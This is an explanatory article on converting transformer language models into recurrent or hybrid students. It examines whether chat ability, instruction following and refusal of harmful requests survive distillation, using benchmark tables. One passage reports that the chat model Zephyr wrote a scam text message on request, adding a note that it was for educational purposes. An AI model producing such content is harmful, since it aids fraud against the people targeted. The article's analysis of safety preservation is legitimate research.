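# Instruction-following and safety behavior after converting a transformer to a recurrent architecture

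## What is replaced, what is kept and what is retrained when a transformer is converted?

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network whose attention layers compare each new piece of text with everything that came before it. Long texts therefore take a lot of time and computation to process. Conversion is one way to reduce this. Engineers replace some or all of a trained transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers, whose memory stays the same size however long the text grows. They then train the converted model, called the student, to imitate the original, called the teacher. A student with no attention layers is a pure recurrent model, and one that keeps some is a hybrid model.

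Several companies train hybrid models from scratch, but that can take trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and a large budget. A small laboratory can afford to convert an existing transformer instead, and can finish in days. It often starts with a chat model already trained to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Whether the converted model still does these things depends on which parts of the network the engineers discard, which they keep, and what text they use for retraining.

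### Attention and its growing cache

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block consists mainly of an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. Both layers add their output to each position's vector, which passes from block to block. After the final block, the model turns the last position's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

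At position $t$ the attention layer multiplies the incoming vector by learned matrices, the projections, to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, each of length $d$. Its output is

$$o_t = \frac{1}{Z_t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\, e^{k_i^\top q_t/\sqrt{d}}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} e^{k_i^\top q_t/\sqrt{d}}$$

The product of a query and a key is large when the two vectors point the same way. Softmax uses exponentials to turn these products into positive weights that add up to one, so the output is an average of the values, weighted toward the best-matching positions. One more projection then feeds this average back into the stack.

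Any later query may match any earlier key, so the model has to store them all. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token, and the layer has to read all of it to produce the next token.

### A state of fixed size

The cache is necessary because of the exponential. Without it, and without the normalizing sum underneath, the output would be $\sum_i v_i (k_i^\top q_t)$, and the query could move outside the sum. What stays inside is a matrix that the layer can update one token at a time. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, derive linear attention, the simplest recurrent layer, in this way:

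$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The state $S_t$ has $d \times d$ entries, whatever the length of the text. With the common size $d = 128$, that is 16,384 numbers. The KV cache for one attention head grows by 256 numbers per token, so it exceeds the size of the state after 64 tokens and is 512 times as large at 32,768 tokens.

This saving makes retrieval less precise. Attention keeps every key separate, but the state adds them all into one matrix, so a query that matches one key also picks up something from every similar key. Practical versions reduce this interference by passing queries and keys through a function that approximates the exponential. Newer recurrent layers such as Mamba, RWKV, Gated DeltaNet and mLSTM also have gates, small learned functions that set how strongly each token writes to the state and how fast older content decays.

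Most recent recipes keep some attention. Raje and colleagues keep every fourth attention layer, or 9 of 36 in the models they convert. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, also keep a quarter, but they choose them by replacing each layer in turn and keeping those whose replacement harms recall most relative to commonsense reasoning. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, give every layer both an attention branch and a recurrent branch, train a weighting between the two on finding random passkeys in long documents, and keep attention where the weighting favors it. Both methods select layers for their role in retrieving information, and neither measures what a layer contributes to following instructions or refusing.

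In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) replace every attention layer with an mLSTM that runs alongside attention over only the latest 512 tokens and the first four. Their student needed about half the teacher's memory and time to generate 131,000 tokens, the kind of saving people convert models to get.

### Post-training leaves no separate part to copy

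A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts with good answers by raising the probability of each token in those answers. Preference optimization follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. In the older procedure, a reward model learns from these pairs to score answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce higher-scoring answers while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. It computes the ratio of the probability the model gives each answer to the probability a reference model gives it, then pushes that ratio up for the preferred answer and down for the other. Refusal training applies the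 same methods to harmful requests, using demonstrations of refusals and pairs in which the refusal is preferred. Developers also include harmless requests that sound alarming, so that the model does not learn to refuse those too.

Fine-tuning for instruction following and safety changes the same matrices that encode the grammar and facts learned in pretraining, and it adds no new component to the network. In ordinary full fine-tuning, those matrices include the attention projections, the MLP layers and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). An engineer who wants to carry refusals over to a student therefore has no separate file or module to copy. Any changes that post-training made to the attention layers go through the conversion along with everything else in those layers.

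### The stages of a conversion

Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) replaced every attention layer in the 7, 32 and 72 billion parameter Qwen2.5 chat models with layers adapted from RWKV. Several later groups built on their recipe, described in *RADLADS*.

Conversion starts by copying everything outside the attention blocks unchanged, including the MLP layers and embeddings. This is standard. For example, the student in *Attention to Mamba* (2026) keeps everything in each layer except the attention, and the student in *LT2* (2026) shares its teacher's embedding, MLP and normalization weights. The recurrent layer also reuses the four attention projections, since it too needs queries, keys, values and an output. The recurrent layer's gates have no counterpart in the teacher, so they start from default values.

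At this point the student has nearly all of the teacher's weights but barely works. In *Taylor-Calibrate*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such students before any training. With a quarter or a half of the attention layers retained, several scored close to chance on a set of twelve standard tasks. Zhou and colleagues then set the gates from measurements of the teacher's attention. For instance, a head that looks back 50 tokens on average gets a memory that halves over about 50 tokens. Students initialized this way and then briefly adjusted layer by layer needed 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer training tokens to reach the same recovery targets. The untrained students are more relevant to the question of which behavior survives conversion, because their MLP weights were all intact, yet the knowledge in those weights was of little use when the new layers passed along the wrong inputs.

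In the alignment stage, Goldstein and colleagues feed the same text to each new layer and the attention layer it will replace, and train the new layer to reduce the squared distance between their outputs. The original model stays frozen. This stage uses 100 million tokens, in sequences of 512. Raje and colleagues, whose recipe has a similar stage, report that the resulting model writes coherent text that is still inaccurate and off topic.

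Next comes distillation proper, in which the student learns to match the teacher's prediction for the next token. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL loss:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y p_T(y)\,\log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

Here $p_T(y)$ is the probability the teacher gives to token $y$, and $p_\theta(y)$ is the student's. Training averages the loss over all positions in the text. Suppose that after a harmful request the teacher gives 90% probability to a token that opens a refusal and 10% to one that opens a helpful answer. If the student gives them 60% and 40%, the loss at that position is 0.23. If it gives them 10% and 90%, the loss is 1.76. The loss is zero only when the two models agree. The KL loss can therefore transfer a refusal quite precisely if the training text contains a harmful request, but on other text, such as a web page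 about beekeeping, it doesn't measure whether the student refuses as the teacher does.

Goldstein and colleagues use 250 to 700 million tokens for this stage. In the original version, they then train the student on another 100 million tokens, in passages of 16,384 tokens, so that it learns to use long contexts. This long-context stage has no teacher. The student learns only to predict the text, as in pretraining, and the loss does not reward it for continuing to act like an assistant. A later variant uses longer passages during distillation and can largely do without the long-context stage.

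The recipe requires 350 to 700 million tokens in total, less than 0.005% of the teachers' training tokens. Aligning and distilling the 72-billion-parameter model took about 61 hours on one machine with eight AMD MI300X processors, and Goldstein and colleagues put the cost of converting it at under $2,000.

### The copied weights do not stay as they were

Goldstein and colleagues retrain the MLP layers during distillation, because freezing them together with the embeddings made the student significantly worse. They suspect that the internal representations have to shift a little to suit the new layers. They keep the learning rate low, close to the teacher's final pretraining rate, to avoid damaging what the MLP layers encode. Even so, because these layers change, there is no guarantee that everything they encode survives the conversion.

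Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024), in *The Mamba in the Llama*, an early recipe for hybrid models, likewise assume that most of the knowledge is stored in the MLP layers. They freeze these layers in the first of three stages and train everything in the other two.

The evidence for that assumption is mixed. When Goldstein and colleagues started the attention projections from scratch, their student was consistently worse but still reasonable, which fits the idea that facts are stored mainly outside those projections. When Wang and colleagues did something similar to a student that kept half its attention, its score on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, dropped from 48% to 26%, which is about chance. The most likely explanation is that Goldstein and colleagues use an alignment stage, which gives the new layers a direct target, while the new layers in the other recipe must learn from the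 final output alone. Both experiments concern knowledge, and refusal behavior may not be stored in the same place as facts.

### What the student reads during retraining

The recipes differ more in their text than in their stages.

| Recipe | Text for learning from the teacher | Later training | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | DCLM (filtered web pages) | DCLM, in longer passages | 350–700 million |
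| Chen and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | FineWeb-Edu, in longer passages | 2.3 billion |
| Raje and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu, computer code, mathematical web pages | The student's own answers to mathematics, retrieval and general instruction prompts | 3 billion |
| Hauzenberger and colleagues, chat models | Mathematics, science, code and chat data, mostly from Nvidia's Nemotron collections | None; averaging the weights of four specialist students | 20 billion |
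| Wang and colleagues | The teacher's answers to prompts from two chat collections, UltraChat and UltraFeedback | Supervised fine-tuning on three instruction collections, then DPO | 20 billion |

The two recipes at the top convert a chat model entirely on web pages. Some of those pages will contain dialogue, but hardly any will show an assistant declining a user's dangerous request. Chen and colleagues warn that their training data may diminish the instruction-following and alignment added in post-training, and they call this a shortcoming of all existing methods for converting to hybrid models. Their warning is based on the choice of data, since their own tests mainly cover commonsense questions and long-context recall. The claim about all existing methods is too broad, because Wang and colleagues trained their hybrid students on chat data throughout.

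One result directly suggests that the text used for conversion affects behavior learned after pretraining. When Goldstein and colleagues converted a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, using only web pages, the student fell into repetitive loops while reasoning. Replacing 10% of the web pages with OpenThoughts, a collection of worked reasoning, removed the loops. The copied weights and the teacher's predictions on web text had therefore not been enough to preserve orderly reasoning. This may not apply equally to refusals, which are much shorter than chains of reasoning and may be less fragile.

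Training on chat data does not guarantee that a converted model keeps its safety behavior. None of the five recipes lists a dataset of harmful requests and refusals, although general chat datasets may include a few. In their loss, Hauzenberger and colleagues give the KL term a weight of 0.1 and ordinary prediction of the training text a weight of 0.9, because training on the KL term alone gave worse students. Their students therefore learn mostly from the answers in the data, whatever their source, and only a little from the teacher. The specialist for chat and instructions makes up only 10% of the final Llama student and 25% of the Qwen student.

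### Three routes by which a behavior can be present afterwards

If a converted model refuses a harmful request, the refusal could have arisen in any of three ways, and testing the finished model will not show which.

A converted model's refusals may come from the weights copied from the teacher. Refusal can survive this way even if the conversion text contains no examples of it, so this is the main hope for students trained on web pages. For this to work, the new layers must learn to pass on the signals that trigger refusal in the teacher, and retraining must not change the copied weights too much. Short training at a low learning rate helps limit that change.

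The student may also have relearned a behavior from the teacher. The KL loss trains the student to match the teacher's predictions on the training text, so what it can relearn is limited by what that text covers. Some recipes widen the coverage by training on answers the teacher generates, or on text the student generates and the teacher scores (on-policy distillation). The teacher can be a different model from the one that supplied the weights. Wang and colleagues built students from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the teacher. If the two models refuse different requests, the student starts with weights that carry one model's refusals and is then trained toward the other's.

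A student's behavior may also come from repeating part of post-training on the student. The behavior then follows the new data, which may or may not resemble the teacher's. Wang and colleagues trained the students of Zephyr, an open chat model, with DPO on the same preference data that Zephyr's developers had used. For the students of Llama 3, they used preference data from two other projects. A student trained this way could refuse reliably and still differ from its teacher in which requests it refuses.

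## Do converted models chat as well as their teachers?

Hybrid students that keep half of their attention layers come close to their teachers on standard chat tests, and some recent students score higher than them. Students with little or no attention usually do worse. The scores alone do not show how much of the teacher's chat ability survived the conversion, because most students with a published chat score had new chat training during or after it.

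### How MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 work

Most of these scores come from two benchmarks in which a strong language model grades the answers. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, math and coding. The tested model answers each question and then a prewritten follow-up. The judge, originally GPT-4, rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average over the two turns.

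AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single-turn prompts. The tested model and GPT-4 Turbo both answer each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo then judges which answer is better. The tested model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Language-model judges tend to prefer long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for differences in length. AlpacaEval 2 figures below are length-controlled unless marked as raw.

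Chat scores depend heavily on the judge and the opponent. In *SimPO*, a paper on preference optimization (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8.1 on MT-Bench when an older version of GPT-4 was the judge and 6.9 when a newer one was. The chat model Zephyr won 91% of its comparisons against an older OpenAI model in the first AlpacaEval, but its raw win rate in AlpacaEval 2 is 11%. A student's score is therefore comparable with its teacher's only if both come from the same judge and the same version of the test.

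Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, warn that GPT-4 as a judge favors models trained on its own output and long answers that may be wrong. MT-Bench scores also change with small differences in training. Zephyr scored 7.00 after one pass over its preference data and 7.34 after three, so a gap of 0.3 between a student and its teacher need not come from the architecture.

Neither benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Zephyr had the best MT-Bench score of any open 7-billion-parameter model at its release, yet it wrote a scam text message when Tunstall and colleagues asked for one, with a note that it was for educational purposes. They had trained it to be helpful and left safety for later work. A student of Zephyr could match its chat score and still rarely refuse harmful requests, because Zephyr itself rarely refuses them.

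### The first full chat evaluation

In August 2024, Wang and colleagues published the first full chat evaluation of converted models. They converted Llama-3-8B-Instruct into student models that kept half, a quarter, an eighth or none of its attention layers and used Mamba or its successor, Mamba2, in place of the rest.

| Model | Attention kept | MT-Bench | First turn | Second turn | AlpacaEval 2 |
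|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | All | 8.00 | – | – | 22.90% |
| Mamba student | Half | 7.35 | 7.82 | 6.88 | 29.61% |
| Mamba student | Quarter | 6.86 | 7.56 | 6.15 | 25.85% |
| Mamba student | Eighth | 6.46 | 6.91 | 6.01 | 20.76% |
| Mamba2 student | Half | 7.32 | 7.93 | 6.70 | 26.78% |
| Mamba2 student | Quarter | 6.74 | 7.24 | 6.24 | 22.75% |
| Mamba2 student | Eighth | 6.48 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 20.25% |
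| Mamba2 student | None | 5.64 | 6.16 | 5.11 | 14.49% |

On MT-Bench, every student scored below the teacher, and scores fell as the share of attention shrank. The student with a quarter of the attention was comparable to the teacher on AlpacaEval 2 but scored more than a point lower on MT-Bench, so Wang and colleagues' description of it as comparable on chat benchmarks is fair only for AlpacaEval 2.

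On AlpacaEval 2, the student with half the attention beat its teacher by 6.7 percentage points. The standard error of each figure is about 1.3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck with the prompts. The Zephyr student with half the attention also beat its teacher on AlpacaEval 2, 20.66% to 13.20%, and nearly matched it on MT-Bench, 7.31 to 7.34. The Zephyr student with an eighth of the attention scored almost a point below its teacher on MT-Bench but still beat it on AlpacaEval 2.

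### Why one score rose while the other fell

The students probably became better at chat because Wang and colleagues trained them with DPO (training on pairs of better and worse answers) in the last stage of the recipe. Replacing attention with a less precise layer is unlikely to have caused the improvement.

Meng and colleagues had applied DPO to the same Llama model without converting it, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 26.0% to 40.3%. DPO also raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score from 17.1% to 26.8%, but its MT-Bench score only rose from 7.5 to 7.6. If conversion lowers both scores and DPO then raises mainly AlpacaEval 2, as it did for Mistral, the result is the pattern in the table.

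The difference may come from the benchmarks' scoring methods. In a head-to-head comparison, a slightly better answer gets a full win, so small improvements across many answers can turn many losses into wins, even if they may not change the ratings on a ten-point scale.

A second set of students supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues also built students from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with half the attention, and the scores they list appear to be for the versions without DPO. The Mamba student scored slightly lower than the original on both MT-Bench (7.7 against 8.0) and AlpacaEval 2 (18.97% against 20.9%).

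Falcon Mamba Instruct, a recurrent model trained from scratch and then fine-tuned without preference optimization, scored 6.40 on MT-Bench, almost the same as the Mamba student with an eighth of the attention. It scored 4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with the student's 21%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the student's DPO training may not account for the whole gap.

It is therefore fairer to compare the student, at 29.61%, with the original model after DPO, at 40.3%. That puts the student about ten points behind its teacher instead of seven ahead. The gap is a rough estimate because the two groups did not use identical training, and their scores for the original model before DPO also differ. Meng and colleagues measured 26.0%, while Wang and colleagues list 22.90%.

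### How much of the chat ability survived?

In an ablation, Wang and colleagues converted Zephyr using different combinations of training stages and measured MT-Bench scores to see what each stage contributed.

| Training | Half of attention kept | Quarter kept |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 5.55 | 5.01 |
| Distillation, then supervised fine-tuning | 5.61 | 4.97 |
| Distillation, then DPO | 5.42 | 4.84 |
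| Distillation, then fine-tuning, then DPO | 6.69 | 6.10 |

After distillation alone, the student with half the attention scored 5.55, which was 1.8 points below Zephyr's 7.34. Fine-tuning and DPO together recovered 1.1 of those points, though neither helped on its own. The 5.55 score does not isolate what the copied weights preserved, because the distillation text was Zephyr's own answers to chat prompts.

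The student's 5.55 is also low compared with the score of an ordinary transformer learning to chat for the first time. Tunstall and colleagues took Zephyr's base model, which had no chat training, and fine-tuned it for one pass over chat data, after which it scored 6.64. The student scored lower even though it started from Zephyr's weights and learned from Zephyr's answers. The two papers may have used different versions of the judge, but a gap of more than a point is hard to explain by that alone.

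The student's conversation got much worse even though its predictions got only slightly worse, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, and a perplexity of 2 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Zephyr's perplexity was 2.02. After distillation on chat data, the student's was 2.09 with half the attention and 2.20 with a quarter. One probable reason for the difference is that perplexity is measured on text written by others, whereas in a conversation the student has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

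The student nearly matched Zephyr only after training on more new data. The ablation used one instruction dataset for fine-tuning, OpenHermes 2.5, and scored 6.69 on MT-Bench and 14.11% on AlpacaEval 2. The final recipe added GenQA and InfinityInstruct, and its student scored 7.31 and 20.66%. Judging by the published recipes, the extra data are the main difference between the two runs. Training after distillation therefore closed nearly all of the gap between 5.55 and Zephyr's 7.34.

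The same fine-tuning and DPO, however, did not produce a working chat model when Wang and colleagues built a student without the teacher's attention projections. That student scored 1.04 on MT-Bench, where the lowest possible rating is 1, and 0.02% on AlpacaEval 2. It also fell to chance on the MMLU knowledge test, so it had lost far more than chat behavior. The experiment shows that the student needs the teacher's projections, but not whether they carry chat behavior in particular or just general skill with language.

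To separate the effect of Zephyr's chat training from that of the student's own training, an engineer could convert the base model, which had no chat training, put it through the same fine-tuning and DPO, and compare it with Zephyr's student. If the two scored the same, Zephyr's chat training would have had no lasting effect. Wang and colleagues did not include this comparison in their ablations.

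### Second turns and a larger teacher

All the students scored lower on the second turn of MT-Bench than on the first. The drop was between 0.7 and 1.4 points for the students of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 1.3 and 1.5 points for the smaller students of Llama-3.2-3B. The recurrent state may be the cause, because answering a follow-up question requires information from earlier in the conversation, and conversion replaces the layers that retrieve it.

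These results do not establish that removing attention makes models worse at follow-ups. Wang and colleagues give no separate turn scores for the original models, which may also do worse on follow-ups. The drop in score also does not grow steadily as attention is removed. Among the Mamba2 students, it was 1.23 points with half the attention and 1.05 with none. The largest drop in their results, 1.7 points, was for Falcon Mamba Instruct, which is not a converted model. Having too few long conversations in the training data could also cause the drop.

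The students of Llama 3.1 came within 0.4 points of the original on MT-Bench, which seems to be the strongest evidence that chat ability survives conversion. However, their teacher was the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama, so they could have lost some of their own ability and made up for it by imitating a better model. In the previous generation, Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 34.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 26.0%. Wang and colleagues do not list chat scores for the 70-billion-parameter teacher, so it is unclear how closely the students followed it.

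### Newer students and a newer judge

Hauzenberger and colleagues replaced every attention layer with an mLSTM and a short attention window. They ran MT-Bench in 2026 with GPT-5.1 as the judge, and also tested two older students, one from Wang and colleagues and one from Goldstein and colleagues. They measured each student's teacher-recovery rate, which is the student's score divided by its teacher's.

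| Student | Original model | Student's MT-Bench | Original's MT-Bench | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mLSTM with attention window | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.05 | 5.08 | 1.19 |
| mLSTM with attention window | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.96 | 5.20 | 1.15 |
| RWKV-7 (Goldstein and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.96 | 5.20 | 0.76 |
| Mamba2, half of attention kept (Wang and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.97 | 5.50 | 0.72 |

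GPT-5.1 gives much lower scores than GPT-4, and the drop is larger for some models than for others. The Mamba2 student had 92% of its teacher's score when GPT-4 was the judge, but only 72% with GPT-5.1. Hauzenberger and colleagues do not explain the difference. Part of it may come from their test settings, such as the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The student may also have learned GPT-4's preferences, which would raise its score with that judge, because GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets behind the student's training.

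The RWKV-7 student gives the best evidence of how much chat ability survives conversion. Goldstein and colleagues converted it using only web pages, so its ability to chat must come almost entirely from the copied weights and whatever the teacher's predictions on web text conveyed. It kept about three quarters of the teacher's score. This slightly overstates how much survived, because even nonsense gets 1 point. Counting from 1 instead of 0, it kept 70%. This partial loss gives some support to Chen and colleagues' warning that conversion on web text may weaken what post-training added, though the student could still hold a conversation of sorts with no full attention left.

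The two mLSTM students scored higher than their teachers in every category that Hauzenberger and colleagues report. The higher scores are good for users, but they are poor evidence that conversion preserved the teachers' behavior, because a perfect copy would score the same as its teacher. The students learned mainly from the answers in newer instruction datasets and only a little from the teachers' predictions. Those answers may be better than what the teachers write, or closer to what GPT-5.1 rates highly. However, the same students scored below their teachers on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

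The organization of the training mattered as well. Hauzenberger and colleagues compared each merged student, made by averaging four subject specialists, with a single student trained on a mixture of all four subjects. Both versions had the same architecture and used 20 billion tokens. The merged Llama student scored 6.05 and the single one 5.45. For Qwen, the scores were 5.96 and 5.55. Differences of this size between students with the same architecture make it hard to judge an architecture by its chat score.

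The software company ServiceNow used less new chat data when it converted a 15-billion-parameter reasoning model. The technical report *Apriel-H1* (2025) describes how Mamba layers replaced 30 of the model's 50 attention layers, the first 25 at once and the other five in two later steps. The developers owned the teacher's fine-tuning data and reused part of it for distillation, mostly worked reasoning in subjects such as mathematics, coding and science. They then fine-tuned the student on more reasoning. Scholak (2025), in slides also titled *Apriel-H1*, gives MT-Bench scores of 8.30 for the teacher and 8.58 for the student. There is no sign of a loss, and the rise is small enough to be noise, but the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest fell from 70 to 65.

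This is better evidence of preservation than the mLSTM results, because the student relearned from the teacher on text the teacher had trained on. The conditions were also favorable. The student kept 40% of its attention, distillation used tens of billions of tokens, and the original fine-tuning data was available. Someone converting another company's open model can seldom get that data.

### When is a student a drop-in replacement?

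Chat is only one of the things a user expects from a replacement model. Hauzenberger and colleagues propose a criterion that covers many benchmarks at once, because an average recovery rate can hide a large loss on one of them. They first choose a tolerance $\alpha$. On benchmark $b$, with $A_S(b)$ the student's score and $A_T(b)$ the teacher's, the student wins or ties if

$$A_S(b) \ge (1-\alpha)\,A_T(b)$$

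The win-and-tie rate $C_\alpha$ is the share of benchmarks on which the student matches or beats the teacher within a tolerance $\alpha$. Under this metric, distillation counts as lossless if $C_0 \ge 0.5$, meaning the student equals or beats the teacher on at least half of the benchmarks with no tolerance. For students that fall short, the reported value is $\alpha^*$, the smallest tolerance at which $C_\alpha$ reaches 0.5, and lower is better.

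Here is an invented example with four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Teacher | Student | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| Coding | 60 | 63 | 1.05 |
| Chat | 8.0 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 90 | 45 | 0.50 |

With no tolerance, the student ties with its teacher in mathematics and wins in coding, so $C_0$ is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. With a 5% tolerance, it also ties in chat, so $C_{0.05}$ is 0.75. It would tie in refusals only with a 50% tolerance. Yet $\alpha^*$ is 0, so the distillation is lossless by definition, even though the student refuses only half as many harmful requests as its teacher.

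The real results have the same weakness in a milder form. The mLSTM student of Llama had an $\alpha^*$ of 0.02 and the student of Qwen 0.05. On the 14 benchmarks for written answers, the Llama student equaled or beat its teacher on six and came within 2% on a seventh, which makes up the half that $\alpha^*$ requires. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 0.20 against the teacher's 0.32, and $\alpha^*$ would be the same if it had scored zero. Hauzenberger and colleagues also plot $C_\alpha$ for a range of tolerances, which does reveal such losses. For anyone deciding whether to replace a model that people already rely on, the worst result often matters more than the middle one. MT-Bench is only one of the 14 benchmarks, and none of them measures refusal.

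### Comparing with an equally trained transformer

Comparing a student with its untouched teacher mixes the effects of the new layers and the new training. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) separate these effects in *Priming* by giving the original transformer the same post-training as the hybrid. They made the hybrids by replacing half of the attention layers in Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

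Whether conversion appears to help or hurt can depend on the baseline. On eight benchmarks, mainly reasoning and tool use, the hybrid averaged 63.0, compared with 59.2 for the original Qwen3-32B and 64.1 for the transformer with the same new training. The training raised the average by almost five points, and the new layers lowered it by about one.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' hybrids for ordinary instruction use, which do not write out long reasoning first, also came close to equally trained transformers. They were compared on a set of short tasks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding, reasoning and following exact instructions. At 8 billion parameters, the transformer averaged 71.2, and the hybrids ranged from 68.0 with Mamba2 to 71.3 with a design that adds a sliding attention window to its recurrent layers. At 32 billion, both hybrids were within 2% of the transformer. The researchers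 list no results for MT-Bench or AlpacaEval 2, so how the new layers affect open-ended conversation when training is equal is still unmeasured.

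## Do converted models still follow instructions when they must write the answer?

In the tests published so far, converted models follow exact instructions less reliably than the original transformers. The loss is clearest in a converted model trained only on web pages. Many papers on conversion miss this loss because they measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer without having it write one. Further training on instructions can recover much of the ability. Training a converted model on its own answers recovers most of its mathematical reasoning, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on instruction-following.

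### One question, two ways of grading

Likelihood scoring gives the model a question followed by each possible answer in turn and computes the probability the model assigns to that answer. Suppose the question is "Which gas do plants absorb during photosynthesis?" and a model assigns 4% to "carbon dioxide", 2% to "oxygen", 0.5% to "nitrogen" and 0.1% to "helium". Carbon dioxide has the highest probability, so the model gets the point.

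In generation scoring, the model writes a response and a program searches it for an answer, giving no point if it finds the wrong one or none. The model in this invented example would start with one of the four answers less than 7% of the time. Otherwise it might restate the question, drift off topic or repeat itself. A model can therefore rank the right answer first but almost never write it.

Likelihood scoring takes little compute and gives the same result every time, so it is convenient for comparing many designs. But it doesn't test the text a model writes, which is what people use and which includes any refusals.

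### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval is a generation benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions a program can check. A prompt might ask for a product description of at least 300 words that contains no commas and ends with a given phrase. The program counts the words, checks for commas and compares the ending. IFEval therefore needs no judge model, whose preferences affect MT-Bench scores.

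The program doesn't check quality, so a dull or false description can pass. A model can also satisfy some instructions by accident, so even a badly broken model scores well above zero. For example, a few garbled words with no commas satisfy an instruction to avoid commas.

### A gap of 0.2 points that grows to 20.8

*When Perplexity Lies* (Kostelec, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of grading on QRWKV6-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter student. It is one of the pure recurrent models that Goldstein and colleagues made from Qwen2.5 chat models using only web pages. The likelihood scores below come from the student's original developers, and Kostelec and colleagues ran the written tests.

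| Benchmark | Teacher, likelihood | Student, likelihood | Teacher, written | Student, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 81.5 | 81.4 | 91.9 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 55.0 | 56.3 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.5 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 71.4 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | – | – | 90.2 | 17.4 |
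| HumanEval (short programs) | – | – | 85.4 | 31.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | – | – | 71.4 | 46.6 |

On the four benchmarks scored both ways, the student averages 0.2 points below its teacher under likelihood scoring and 20.8 points below when it must write the answer. Its IFEval score is about two thirds of the teacher's. The drop is much larger on GSM8K, where a solution takes several steps.

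Raje and colleagues tested the same student separately and found the same pattern. The student kept 97% of its teacher's average on six likelihood-scored benchmarks, but its GSM8K score fell from 91.9 to 27.4. The exact GSM8K score evidently depends on the test settings, but both groups found a large drop.

Writing is probably not the only reason for the 20.8-point gap. The teacher's score on ARC-Challenge rises from 55.0 to 87.7 when it writes its answers, so the two versions of the test must differ in difficulty, most likely because the written version shows all the options together and the likelihood version presents each one separately. A student that has trouble matching options to their letters would then lose points on the written version even if it only had to write one letter. MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, also lists its options in the prompt, and Raje and colleagues found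 a ten-point loss on it under likelihood scoring, from 74.3 to 64.2. Likelihood scoring can therefore detect some of the damage if the benchmark is well chosen. This objection does not apply to IFEval or GSM8K, which are not multiple-choice tests.

Wang and colleagues' *The Mamba in the Llama* reports MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 scores, which are for written answers. Kostelec and colleagues are therefore unfair to count it among the conversion papers that report only likelihood scores, a practice they call typical. Their criticism does fit the conversion of QRWKV6-7B-Instruct, which writes poorly, though its developers' own scores barely showed this.

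### A controlled comparison on a small model

QRWKV6-7B-Instruct has no attention and its developers used no chat data, so its result cannot show which of the two did more harm. Kostelec and colleagues therefore converted a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, into four students with the same training. Two students keep 7 of the teacher's 28 attention layers and two keep none. For the replacement layers they used either Mamba2 or Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a newer recurrent layer that writes to its state more selectively. In the notation used earlier for linear attention, KDA computes

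$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The factor containing $k_t k_t^\top$ erases part of what the state holds for the current key, and the last term writes the new value. The step size $\beta_t$ controls how much of the old value is replaced. The vector $\alpha_t$ gives each dimension of the key its own forgetting rate, whereas Mamba2 uses one rate for all of them.

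After a short alignment, each student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on 500 million tokens of web pages and then on 500 million tokens of answers to instructions.

| Model | Attention layers | IFEval | GSM8K | ARC-Easy, written | ARC-Easy, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 28 | 57.1 | 57.5 | 70.8 | 55.6 |
| Hybrid KDA | 7 | 46.7 | 34.5 | 63.5 | 52.5 |
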